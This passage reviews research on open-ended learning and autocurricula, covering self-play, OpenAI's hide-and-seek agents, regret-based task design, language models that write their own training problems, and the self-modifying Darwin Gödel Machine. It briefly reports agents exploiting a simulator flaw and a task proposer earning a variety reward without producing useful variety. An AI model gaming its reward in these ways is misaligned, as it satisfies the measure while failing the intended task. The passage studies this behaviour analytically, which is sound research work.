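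A competitor has to choose a strategy and learn how to carry it out. In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker that would do better inside a shelter still has to learn to drag a ramp to the wall, line it up and climb over. A few changes of strategy can therefore create a long series of learning problems. The series ends if one side wins for good, if the strategies start to repeat, or if the players run out of new strategies to find.

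### How the pressure ends

An agent learns by comparing what it did when it won with what it did when it lost. If its chance of winning is p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for evenly matched players, about 0.001 for an agent that wins one game in a thousand, and zero for one that never wins. An agent that always loses gets the same result for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt, so it can't learn from the results, and neither can its opponent, which always wins. Self-play avoids this in a symmetric game such as Go, where an agent wins about half its games against a copy of itself, but it offers less protection when the two sides have different roles.

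Repetition in self-play is hard to notice because the players keep changing. Leibo and colleagues point out that each turn of a rock-paper-scissors cycle may involve different movements while the underlying challenges stay the same. A measure that compared only the movements could therefore show steady novelty. Leibo and colleagues also cite an analysis that found such cycles in Go, among versions of AlphaGo and Zen, the strongest Go program before AlphaGo.

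Leibo and colleagues expect players in a game with few strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each gesture a third of the time has reached this point and has nothing left to learn. Go and chess also have finitely many strategies, but so many that self-play seems to keep finding new ones. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later dropped some of them for new variations. So forgetting an old strategy can be a sign of progress, though it can also cause cycles.

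### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top to show how cycles relate to progress. Height represents transitive strength, where if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Width represents the number of cycles among strategies of about the same strength. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

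They find this shape by grouping strategies with a method called Nash clustering. They find an equilibrium of the whole game, remove the strategies it uses, and repeat with the remaining strategies until none are left. In a made-up game with five strategies, one beats all the others, one loses to all the others, and the three in between beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. The first equilibrium uses only the best strategy, the second uses the three middle strategies equally, and the third uses only the worst. The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, so the game has the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

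The same example shows why self-play needs a range of opponents. If a learner trains only against the middle strategy "rock", both "paper" and the best strategy win every game. Training then does not favor the best one, and a learner that moves to "paper" has entered the cycle. Against "rock" and "paper" together, only the best strategy always wins. A wider cycle can require more opponents, since one of its strategies may beat several others. The number of opponents a system needs therefore depends on how wide the game is at the learner's current level.

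Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a large class of games has this geometry, using the fact that play unfolds over time. Roughly, players can use early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then let the signals determine who wins. With enough moves to spare, they can create any pattern of wins and losses, including long cycles. Strong players can't waste moves like this, so cycles become rarer near the top. The researchers also sampled strategies from nine real games and found the expected shape.

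Human play gives some independent support. *JiangJun* (2023), which presents a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), analysed over 10,000 human games from an online platform and found the largest Nash clusters at middle ratings. Such a result depends partly on the sample, since researchers see more strategies from a rating band with more players and can therefore find more cycles there.

This shape means that successful self-play eventually stops producing novelty. A learner can stall in the wide middle by cycling through strategies. If it gets past the middle, it finds fewer and fewer distinct ways to play well. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw and have no better strategies to discover. The rules of Go also determine where the narrow part is, though it may be too far away to matter in practice.

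### Who supplies the game

Self-play therefore solves only part of the "problem problem", the bottleneck in creating tasks, because the opponent supplies new challenges only within a game that somebody still has to create. Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will produce enough diversity.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that cooperation might produce challenges that competition can't. Suppose several herders share a pasture. Each gains by adding animals, but if they all do, they ruin the grass. The group can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but punishing takes effort, and each herder would rather leave it to the others. If they hire a guard, they have to make sure the guard is honest. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one such dilemma always creates another, so groups may face a series of problems that grows in scope. They cite simulations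 in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much from a common resource, but they list the general claim as an open question.

Cooperation doesn't explain why challenges accumulate instead of repeating, since other animals also compete and cooperate. Leibo and colleagues attribute the accumulation in humans to long cultural memory, which lets people keep old innovations while they work on new ones. Keeping a large set of past opponents gives a self-play system a crude version of this memory. It prevents some cycles but can't add to the game's rules.

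### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known example of an autocurriculum in a simulated physical setting. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a space with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

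After that, the hiders received 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if any seeker could see any hider. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area. They received no reward for touching boxes or ramps, yet up to six strategies appeared in turn.

| Strategy | Team | First appeared after about |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | the start of training |
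| Building shelters from boxes | hiders | 25 million games |
| Climbing in by ramp | seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | hiders | 110 million |
| Riding a box to the shelter | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | hiders | later than 380 million |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But the simulation let agents push themselves along even when standing on an object. The seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it, and ride it to the shelter. Anyone who stopped the experiment at 300 million games would have seen no new strategy for almost 200 million games, and could easily have called this a plateau.

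That mistaken expectation is also a reason for caution about Baker and colleagues' claim that the strategy space is "inherently bounded" and that the game, as it stands, will probably not produce a seventh strategy. They are probably right, since boxes and ramps have only so many uses. But this is a judgement about the game, and they don't support it with a long run that produced no new strategy after the sixth stage. The fifth stage also came from a flaw in the simulation, which shows that the designers didn't know everything their game allowed.

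The score did not reliably show whether the agents had stalled. It can stay level while both teams improve, because their gains can cancel out. The hiders' score also kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far agents moved objects and how many they locked, but these measures had a limit too, since choosing them required knowing which behaviors to look for.

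### Stalls that came from the settings

Whether the agents reached the later stages depended on how the researchers trained them. At the default batch size, each update of the network used 64,000 short segments of play, and the agents took 132 million games and 34 hours to learn ramp defence. With batches of 32,000 they needed only slightly more games, but with 16,000 or 8,000 training never converged. During training, a second network estimates how well each agent is doing, and it normally sees the whole scene. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps within the same computing budget.

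The layout also affected how many strategies appeared. With random walls, all six appeared, even with one agent on each side. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages, and games with one agent on each side reached only two. In some two-stage runs, hiders carried boxes around as shields and never built shelters. Small-batch runs stalled because the agents didn't learn strategies that the game still allowed, whereas removing the walls probably made some strategies less useful or harder to discover.

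One variant shows how a side might win permanently. Baker and colleagues scattered food across the floor, rewarded the seekers for collecting it and penalised the hiders by the same amount. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. The researchers describe this strategy as extremely effective and report no counter-strategy from the seekers.

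### What the players could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues tested whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything more general by training them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents first trained to explore unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites.

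They did slightly worse than the explorers at counting boxes that had gone out of sight. In building a shelter around an object, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch but learned more slowly. This is surprising, because hiders had spent most of their training building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused in further training.

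The later strategies helped with some of these tasks but not others, so a new strategy in the game was weak evidence of a new ability outside it. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning. First-stage agents were the best at counting, and the ability later disappeared. On the two building tasks, agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as agents that had.

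### Choosing from a vast set of tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind tried to avoid the limits of a single game by generating many. Each task in its XLand environment combines a game, a 3D world and a set of other players. Games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and small changes to a world produce a smooth range of physical challenges. The researchers trained successive generations of agents and reported broad ability on tasks outside the training set.

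In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) extended XLand with rules that transform objects and trained an agent called AdA in it. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch, leaving a purple cube. They could hide some or all of a rule, so AdA had to experiment. It got several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them.

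The extended space contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, most of which are too easy or too hard for any given agent. Bauer and colleagues used prioritised level replay to choose among them. This method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. The system occasionally tries a random new task, and if its estimated regret is high enough, it replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive. The agent trains only on archived tasks. As the agent improved, the archived tasks became more complex, although the method didn't reward complexity. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on random tasks.

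The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that it had not trained on, and it improved with further attempts on more than 80% of them. On 30 tasks written by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players. But people could solve a few that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training, even though it included an enormous number of tasks.

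When Bauer and colleagues increased the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters, scores rose, especially on the tasks where agents did worst. Agents also did better when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks rather than 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more from the larger pool. Simpler terrain could reduce the benefit of a larger network.

### Did AdA level off?

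Hughes and colleagues, four of whom had worked on AdA, attribute its one-month plateau to the task space and the size of the network. They think that with ten times more computation AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. The AdA study gives this some support but does not show a strict plateau. When Bauer and colleagues compared network sizes, improvement had slowed at every size, but they said they had not trained the agents until their scores stopped rising.

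The scores also measure success rather than novelty. Bauer and colleagues divided AdA's reward on each test by the reward of a version trained further on the test tasks. An agent near that level has little room to improve its score, even if it is still learning new things that the test doesn't cover. Hughes and colleagues don't say how they measured novelty, and they didn't fit a curve with a ceiling. The published evidence therefore establishes a slowdown, but it can't show whether novelty would have stopped.

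AdA had not run out of tasks either. Hughes and colleagues describe the environment as having 25 billion possible tasks, but this was only the pool that Bauer and colleagues sampled from a much larger space. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, and the shortest attempt at a task lasted 75 steps. Even if every attempt had been that short and on a new task, the agent could have trained on only 1.3 billion tasks, or about 5% of the pool. If the task space did hold AdA back, it was likely because the remaining tasks offered too little that was new, as probably happened in the first version of POET.

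The experiments on size don't settle the cause either. They show that a larger network or pool gives a better score after a given amount of training, but the larger version may eventually reach a higher score or may only learn faster. To find out, someone would have to train the small and large versions until both stopped improving.

### What minimising regret guarantees

Regret also forms the basis of a more formal approach, called unsupervised environment design. Its best-known early method is PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020. A teacher designs environments and a student tries to solve them. A teacher that earned points whenever the student failed would simply build mazes with no exit, so PAIRED rewards it for the student's regret instead. For a policy π in environment θ,

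regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected reward and π′ ranges over all possible policies. A maze with no exit has zero regret because nobody can do better than the student. A maze that the student has mastered also has zero regret. The teacher does best with mazes that can be solved but that the student can't yet solve.

Calculating regret exactly would require knowing the best possible policy. PAIRED instead trains a second student and estimates regret by subtracting the first student's reward from the second's. Training pushes the teacher and the second student to increase this difference and the first student to reduce it. If both students fail at a solvable problem, the estimated regret is zero, so the teacher can overlook that problem.

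The guarantee comes from treating the teacher and student as opponents in a zero-sum game. At equilibrium, the student's policy has the smallest worst-case regret over all the environments the teacher can build. If some policy is optimal in every one of those environments, the student's policy must be too, because otherwise the teacher could choose an environment where the student falls short.

This result is a useful guarantee of robustness, but it doesn't guarantee continuing novelty. In the best case, regret falls to zero in every environment, so the teacher has no reason to prefer one over another and the curriculum ends. At an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy. The result also covers only the environments that the teacher can describe, and it doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. The players might instead cycle through strategies, as they can in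 other competitive games.

A curriculum can stall while the student still has plenty to learn. Suppose two mazes look identical to the student, but one has a reward of 1 on the left and the other has it on the right, and each allows a single attempt. A student that guesses evenly earns 0.5 on average in each maze, while a policy that always goes to the correct side earns 1, so the student's regret is 0.5 in both. Favouring one side would raise its regret in the maze with the reward on the other side. Suppose the student also has a regret of 0.4 in each of a hundred ordinary mazes that it could learn to solve. A teacher that always picks the maze with the highest regret will keep returning to the two identical-looking mazes, where more practice doesn't help. The student's worst-case regret is already as low as possible, so the guarantee holds even though the student hasn't learned the hundred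 ordinary mazes.

ACCEL makes small edits to courses instead of training a teacher. It has the same kind of guarantee, about what the student would be like if the process reached an equilibrium.

### A model that watches the game

In July 2026, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco tried to replace such scores with a model that watches the agents play (*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*). The agents worked as a team against the built-in opponent in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. After each stage of training, the model received a video of one battle, the team's win rate and a list of past tasks, then recommended the next task.

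They argue that a win rate can hide progress. In one example, the agents gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single enemy. The agents had won no battles on this task, but the model recommended more practice, and their win rate rose to about 80%. Using video addresses one way learning can stop when an opponent always wins, because a video can show how close the losing side came.

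Pantè and colleagues kept three battle maps out of every curriculum, then trained the agents for a further 10 million steps on each map before testing them on it. The table gives the average share of battles won.

| Method of choosing tasks | Ten marines against eleven | Three stalkers against four zealots | Three stalkers and five zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with video | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
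| Same model, text only | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Prioritised replay, better version | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Compared with text alone, the video made a large difference on the second map, a clear one on the third, and hardly any on the first. Random choice beat both versions of prioritised replay on the first and third maps, perhaps partly because the replay curricula contained little variety. So choosing tasks by estimated learning potential can do worse than choosing at random. This doesn't contradict AdA's results, since Bauer and colleagues used the method with a very different agent and billions of tasks.

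The experiment couldn't show a plateau. Each curriculum had 16 tasks, with 10 million training steps on each. The model chose from 12 maps at ten levels of difficulty, or 120 combinations at most, so it would eventually have run out of new tasks however good its recommendations were. Pantè and colleagues call the curriculum open-ended because it doesn't aim at a particular final task, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would keep producing new tasks.

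### Hide-and-seek with pretrained players

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One hider prepared the scene, then handed over to one seeker. Both saw only first-person images, which a neural network generated from the simulated geometry. They acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each agent reviewed its own play and added notes to a "playbook" that it could use in later rounds.

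The hider built a shelter by round 4, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. These took at most 20 and 50 games, compared with about 25 million and 100 million in the original experiment. Chi and colleagues caution that the difference is not simply a gain in efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover what objects were for, whereas the new agents' training data already contained information about ramps and walls, so they mainly had to learn to handle them. That data may also have described the strategies themselves, since the 2019 experiment was widely publicised.

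The playbooks resemble the cultural memory that Leibo and colleagues consider necessary for innovations to accumulate. An agent that writes down how to defeat an old trick is less likely to forget how, which could prevent some cycles. But Chi and colleagues didn't test this, for example by comparing agents with and without playbooks over many rounds of hide-and-seek.

They describe a single recorded run and report neither ramp defence nor box riding, so it is not known whether the new players would have gone through the later stages, skipped them or found others. They also did not measure novelty, so they could not tell whether it levelled off. They ran the same procedure in four other simulated worlds for four rounds, scoring one episode per round. In one of these worlds, two dogs herding sheep scored 60, 90.1, 87.6 and 88.3 out of 100. The last three scores are weak evidence of a stall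 because each comes from a single episode and because the dogs had already penned all four sheep by round 2, which left them little to improve except their speed.

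## Open-ended search driven by language models

The model that Pantè and colleagues used could only choose its next task from 120 existing ones, but language models can also write new tasks. Researchers now use them to propose the next variation, write environments as code, and judge whether the result is interesting. Earlier open-ended systems left this work to random mutation, fixed formulas or a human designer.

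Using language models removes some of the earlier limits. A random bit flip often breaks a self-copying program, but a model trained on code tends to make changes that a programmer might make. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early method, Evolution through Large Models, which used language models as mutation operators. Writing environments as code removes the limit that POET's designers set when they chose a course's features, since a few lines of Python can add a door. A model trained on human writing can also reject trivial variety, such as an endless series of goals in slightly different places.

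Other ceilings remain. The code still has to run in a simulator, and the agent's body and network still limit what it can learn.

### How OMNI-EPIC makes a task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) is POET's closest successor of this kind. Its tasks are for a simulated robot that can move forward or back, turn left or right, jump or stay still. The archive starts with three short task descriptions, one of which involves crossing a bridge with gaps.

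Each cycle starts from a randomly chosen task in the archive. The program retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including some that the robot failed, and a language model uses them to propose a new task in ordinary words. A language model then writes Python code that builds the scene, moves its parts, gives rewards and ends the attempt. For a bridge with moving segments, the code might reward the robot for progress and end the attempt when it falls off. If the code doesn't run, the model receives the error messages and revises the code, up to five times.

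Next, a language model compares the task with its closest matches in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. The check is necessary because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive.

Training begins only after this check. The robot starts with the policy it learned for the most similar solved task. After training, separate code tests whether the robot succeeded. For the task "run forward", for example, the reward might increase with speed, while the success test checks only whether the robot has passed a certain point. If the robot fails, the model revises the environment and the robot tries again. After a set number of failures, the system records the task in the archive as failed.

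In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the model then proposed a bridge with both. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the model proposed one with fewer obstacles. When it failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the model left pushing out of later platform tasks. These changes keep the tasks learnable, but a model that avoids whatever has failed could abandon skills the robot might learn later.

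### A rising curve over a short run

In their longest run, which lasted 200 iterations, Faldor and colleagues saved computation by leaving out learning and assuming that the robot could solve every task. The starting descriptions contained no moving objects, but later tasks had levers, buttons, moving platforms and moving obstacles. Some tasks repeated one idea in different settings, such as fetching an object outdoors, in connected rooms or on two levels joined by a ramp. The run shows how varied the proposed tasks were, but not whether a robot could have learned them.

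Five shorter runs included training. In one of these, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one more. Faldor and colleagues tracked progress by adapting ANNECS, POET's count of new environments solved. They added the condition that a language model must rate the task as interesting compared with those already solved. The count rose throughout the runs and was significantly higher than in versions of the system without the archive or without any judgement of interest. They call the result a "new high watermark" for the field.

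However, a couple of dozen tasks are too few to show whether the system would stall. The count also favours the full system over the version without judgements of interest, because a language model's judgements both guide its search and determine the score.

Faldor and colleagues also measured diversity separately by placing text embeddings of the tasks on a two-dimensional grid and counting the occupied squares. The full system's tasks occupied more squares than either control's, with a reported p-value below 0.05. But they ran each version only three times, and with three runs per version, the exact form of their statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of the full system beats every control run.

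The success test is another weak point. When 50 people judged the robot's attempts, their judgments matched the code's results only 72.7% of the time. After a false success, the archive records a skill that the robot lacks, and the system may use the faulty policy as the starting point for another task.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator limits what the model can create, and suggest letting the model modify simulators or write new ones. They also can't rule out that some of the environments it created resemble ones in its training data, although they searched online and found no exact matches.

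### Searching for programs

When the artifact is a program that solves a stated problem, a computer can do most of the evaluation. A language model changes programs from an archive, the computer runs and scores the new versions, and the better ones are used to produce further versions. Hughes and colleagues cite FunSearch, which evolved programs that represent new mathematical knowledge.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system of this kind, found a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices of one small size, an improvement that people had not found in decades of trying. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), an investor's account of a talk by Edward Hughes, describes the result too broadly, as a more efficient matrix-multiplication algorithm than any known since 1969.

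Bad proposals do little harm when scoring is automatic, because a program that gives wrong answers gets a low score. But a person still has to supply the problem and the scoring program. The search for the fastest way to multiply two matrices of a given size ends when no faster way exists, much as Avida's programs could earn nothing more once they had performed every task on the list. Hughes and colleagues describe extending this kind of search beyond specific domains as an open problem.

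### Models that write their own exercises

Language models can also write problems for their own training. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and a verifier, usually a program, checks the answers. Two papers from 2025 use this method. Absolute Zero uses a single language model as both proposer and solver, while R-Zero trains two models that start as copies of the same model.

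*CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common form of the proposer's reward. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − s, provided that s is above 0 and below 1. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 7/8, while one solved seven times earns 1/8. This should push the proposer towards harder problems as the solver improves, as an opponent does in a game.

The early gains often don't last. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), training can become unsustainable or even collapse. One cause is that some methods require variety only within each batch, so the proposer can repeat types of problem in later batches. Another is that they measure variety by wording, so problems about trains, taps and fog can all count as different even though they require the same calculation.

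The rewards may not show this. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) followed a system through nine rounds of self-play on three types of reasoning problem. Rewards gradually rose on all three, but the measured amount of learnable structure in the generated problems was highly unstable. The study also reproduced a "reward seesaw", a shift of reward between proposer and solver first seen in Absolute Zero. Without a matching change in learnable structure, such a shift suggests that one role is gaining at the other's expense and that neither is learning anything new.

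### Proposers that repeat themselves

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model both to write games in Python and to play them. The model also writes a hint for each game, and regret is estimated as the player's average reward with the hint minus its average reward without it. In one game about audio, the player averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. The hint replaces the second student used in PAIRED. The model's reward for writing a game combines the estimated regret with a bonus for difficulty, which is highest when the player wins 40% to 60% of the time.

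The proposer also draws on 15,000 human-written documents on mathematics and science, and on a memory of earlier games that had high regret. The main run lasted 400 training steps and used a model with 30 billion parameters. The table compares this run with versions that lacked some of these parts. Each score is the version's best average on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles.

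| Version | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without the memory | 53.2 |
| Without the documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory or training of the proposer | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

The versions without the memory or the documents peaked near step 111 and then declined, falling below the untrained model on some tests. The player trained on the fixed set of games peaked near step 175, even though a stronger model had written those games. The full version avoided the early decline and kept its gains late into the run, at least for 400 steps.

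Without the documents, the proposer began repeating itself, and between steps 290 and 312 it wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By one measure, this version produced about 4 effectively distinct games per 100, compared with 68 for the full version. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that uses only its own output has no outside source of novelty, so it narrows to the patterns it already tends to produce. They cite Ivison (2026), in which rewarding variety directly also failed because the proposer earned the reward without producing useful variety.

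But variety alone wasn't enough. The version that kept the documents but lacked both the memory and the training of the proposer produced the most diverse games, about 70 distinct ones per 100, yet had the worst score, almost 10 points below the untrained model. The memory and training evidently helped keep the games at a useful difficulty, although the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

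Training changed the games. The share of physics games whose opening text gave away the formula the player needed fell from 25% to 5% over the run. Even so, only about a third of the games were suitably difficult by the end, meaning that the player won between 20% and 80% of the time.

The documents keep the proposer's games varied by supplying ideas people have already had. In the main run, the proposer replaced its 24 games every four steps, so the player trained on at most 2,400. If each game drew on one document, the run used less than a sixth of the collection. It therefore couldn't show whether the proposer would start to repeat itself after using all the documents.

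The gains were also uneven. Four puzzle categories account for about four-fifths of the total improvement, while scores on the two competition mathematics tests rose by about one point each. Of the eight tests, the puzzles are probably the most similar to the training games. Liu and colleagues note that such tests measure performance on fixed tasks, not open-ended growth.

### What the verifier has to keep out

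A proposer that never repeats itself can still ruin the training data with problems that have no definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the check on which problems enter training from the reward for solving them. Their solver had to predict the output of short Python programs. When the check was on, a program entered training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

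Two rewards were tried for the solver. The first gave credit for matching the true output. The second compared 16 answers to the same problem and scored each by the share that agreed with it. If all 16 answers make the same mistake, they all get full marks under the second reward, and equal scores give no signal for changing the solver.

The researchers also tried both the true output and the proposer's own answer as the reference for estimating difficulty in the proposer's reward. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial programming language whose programs always return a single number. The untrained model scored 0.14 on the Python test and about 0.53 on the test in the artificial language.

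| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python, check on | Python, check off | Small language, check on | Small language, check off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Own answer | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Own answer | True output | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |

With the check on, the solver learned in every combination they tried, even when its reward didn't depend on the truth. With it off, every Python run collapsed. The training data filled with programs whose printed output depended on accidents such as the order in which Python stores items. In the small language, where such programs can't be written, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level. Pu and colleagues' results are strong evidence that ambiguous problems must stay out of training,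 but an explicit check isn't the only way to keep them out.

A small leak in the check can go unnoticed. When the check let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems held up. When it let through 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs collapsed, but an average over several kinds of test still looked normal.

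The check prevents collapse, but Pu and colleagues report that even stable runs reach a ceiling, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to generate new problems.

### Flawed problems that look learnable

The rule that selects problems can also fail. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) evolved a set of school-level mathematics problems while a model trained on them. Their method keeps a problem if it has high learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. Learnability is highest when the model succeeds half the time, as with wins and losses in self-play.

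The same model writes new versions of the problems. It can change the setting, add irrelevant details or alter the mathematics. One problem asks how long a fog bank takes to cross a city 72 miles wide if it covers 9 miles every 256 minutes. The answer is 2,048 minutes. In an altered version, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side. The model's answer, 384 minutes, is correct if the speed falls steadily with time. If it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399 minutes, and a solver that reasoned well and gave that answer could receive no reward.

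The method improved results on problems similar to those in training. On versions of the original problems made harder by one added clause, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 83.7% when the model could make all three kinds of change. Training instead on the original problem templates with new numbers lowered accuracy to 63.4%, perhaps because these simple problems disrupted what the model had already learned. On MATH-500, which is less similar to the training problems, accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 69.6%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

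Röpke and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of evolution and used GPT-5 mini to check how many of the generated problems were invalid. When the model generating the problems could make all three kinds of change, 43.7% were invalid before training and 36.6% after. When it could change only the setting, the invalid share rose from 22.2% before training to 35.7% after.

Training also reversed the relationship between learnability and validity. Before training, problems with high learnability were less likely to be invalid, so the selection rule helped remove errors. After training, they were more likely to be invalid, possibly because a strong solver gets most sound problems right. A problem it solves 98% of the time has a learnability of only about 0.02. A flawed problem whose listed answer matches the solver's half the time scores 0.25, the maximum, so the rule favors it.

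Röpke and colleagues suggest that new and correct problems become harder to write as the solver improves, while training doesn't directly improve the proposer. SPADE trains both roles, which may partly explain why it lasted longer than its untrained version. But a better proposer won't help much if the selection rule still favors flawed problems, so a system like this also needs a verifier that improves with the solver or doesn't depend on it.

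### A forecast about passive data

SPADE's reliance on human documents is relevant to a 2024 forecast by Hughes and colleagues. They predicted that the trend of improving foundation models by scaling alone on passive data, meaning data collected in advance, "will soon plateau", and thought it would not be enough to reach superhuman intelligence.

They argued that nobody could efficiently collect a suitable dataset beforehand, because making discoveries requires reacting to what one has already found. People also rarely keep orderly records of how ideas and inventions develop, so a model trained on the finished results gets little information about the process. They didn't claim that such a dataset was impossible, since the data used to train any future superhuman system would be one.

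Nobody has tested the forecast cleanly, because developers have not relied on passive data alone. Liu and colleagues say recent gains in language-model agents come increasingly from learning through experience in environments that give rewards. They cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on such environments. Continued progress therefore doesn't refute the forecast. Such spending wouldn't confirm it either, because laboratories might add reinforcement learning as a cheaper way to improve their models even if more passive data would still help.

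A better test would train a series of increasingly large models on passive data, with no reinforcement learning or the same small amount for each, and fit curves to their scores. The forecast would also need a date and a measure, since almost any result could be consistent with "soon". SPADE and DéjàQ can't replace this test because both start from models already trained on vast amounts of passive data.

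### An agent that edits its own code

In the 2025 talk that Air Street Press describes, Hughes went further and proposed AI systems that do AI research by suggesting theories, writing experiments to test them and using the results to improve themselves. The account gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as a recent example. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help.

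Since such proofs are impractical, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead. It starts with a simple programming agent, made up of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. At each iteration, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines records of its own test attempts, suggests an improvement and rewrites its code accordingly. The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can edit code.

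Over 80 iterations, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents developed ways to view selected lines of a file, edit more precisely, and try several solutions before choosing one. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents, so the archive helped by keeping versions that a search for immediate gains would have discarded.

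Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never helped write the next ones. Its scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. It made very little progress because a bad change made later improvements harder.

Picking the best of many agents can exaggerate progress. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search but 30.7% on the full set. This was still well above the original agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so most of its improvements carried over to a test not used in its development.

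The best evidence of a feedback loop comes from the version in which the original agent made all the changes. Improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. But this doesn't show that progress accelerated, which would require the gain per iteration or per unit of computation to grow as the agents improved. A more direct test would give early and late agents the same code to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that an agent with a higher score on programming tests is also better at improving itself.

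The language model, the test problems and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues expect the language model to limit progress. The value of the improved code depended heavily on the model that used it. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the best agent solved 59.5% of the problems, while the original agent solved 19.0%. With o3-mini, the best agent solved only 33.0%.

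Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving or stalled. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive. The best agent matched a leading open-source agent designed by people but fell short of the best closed-source agents.
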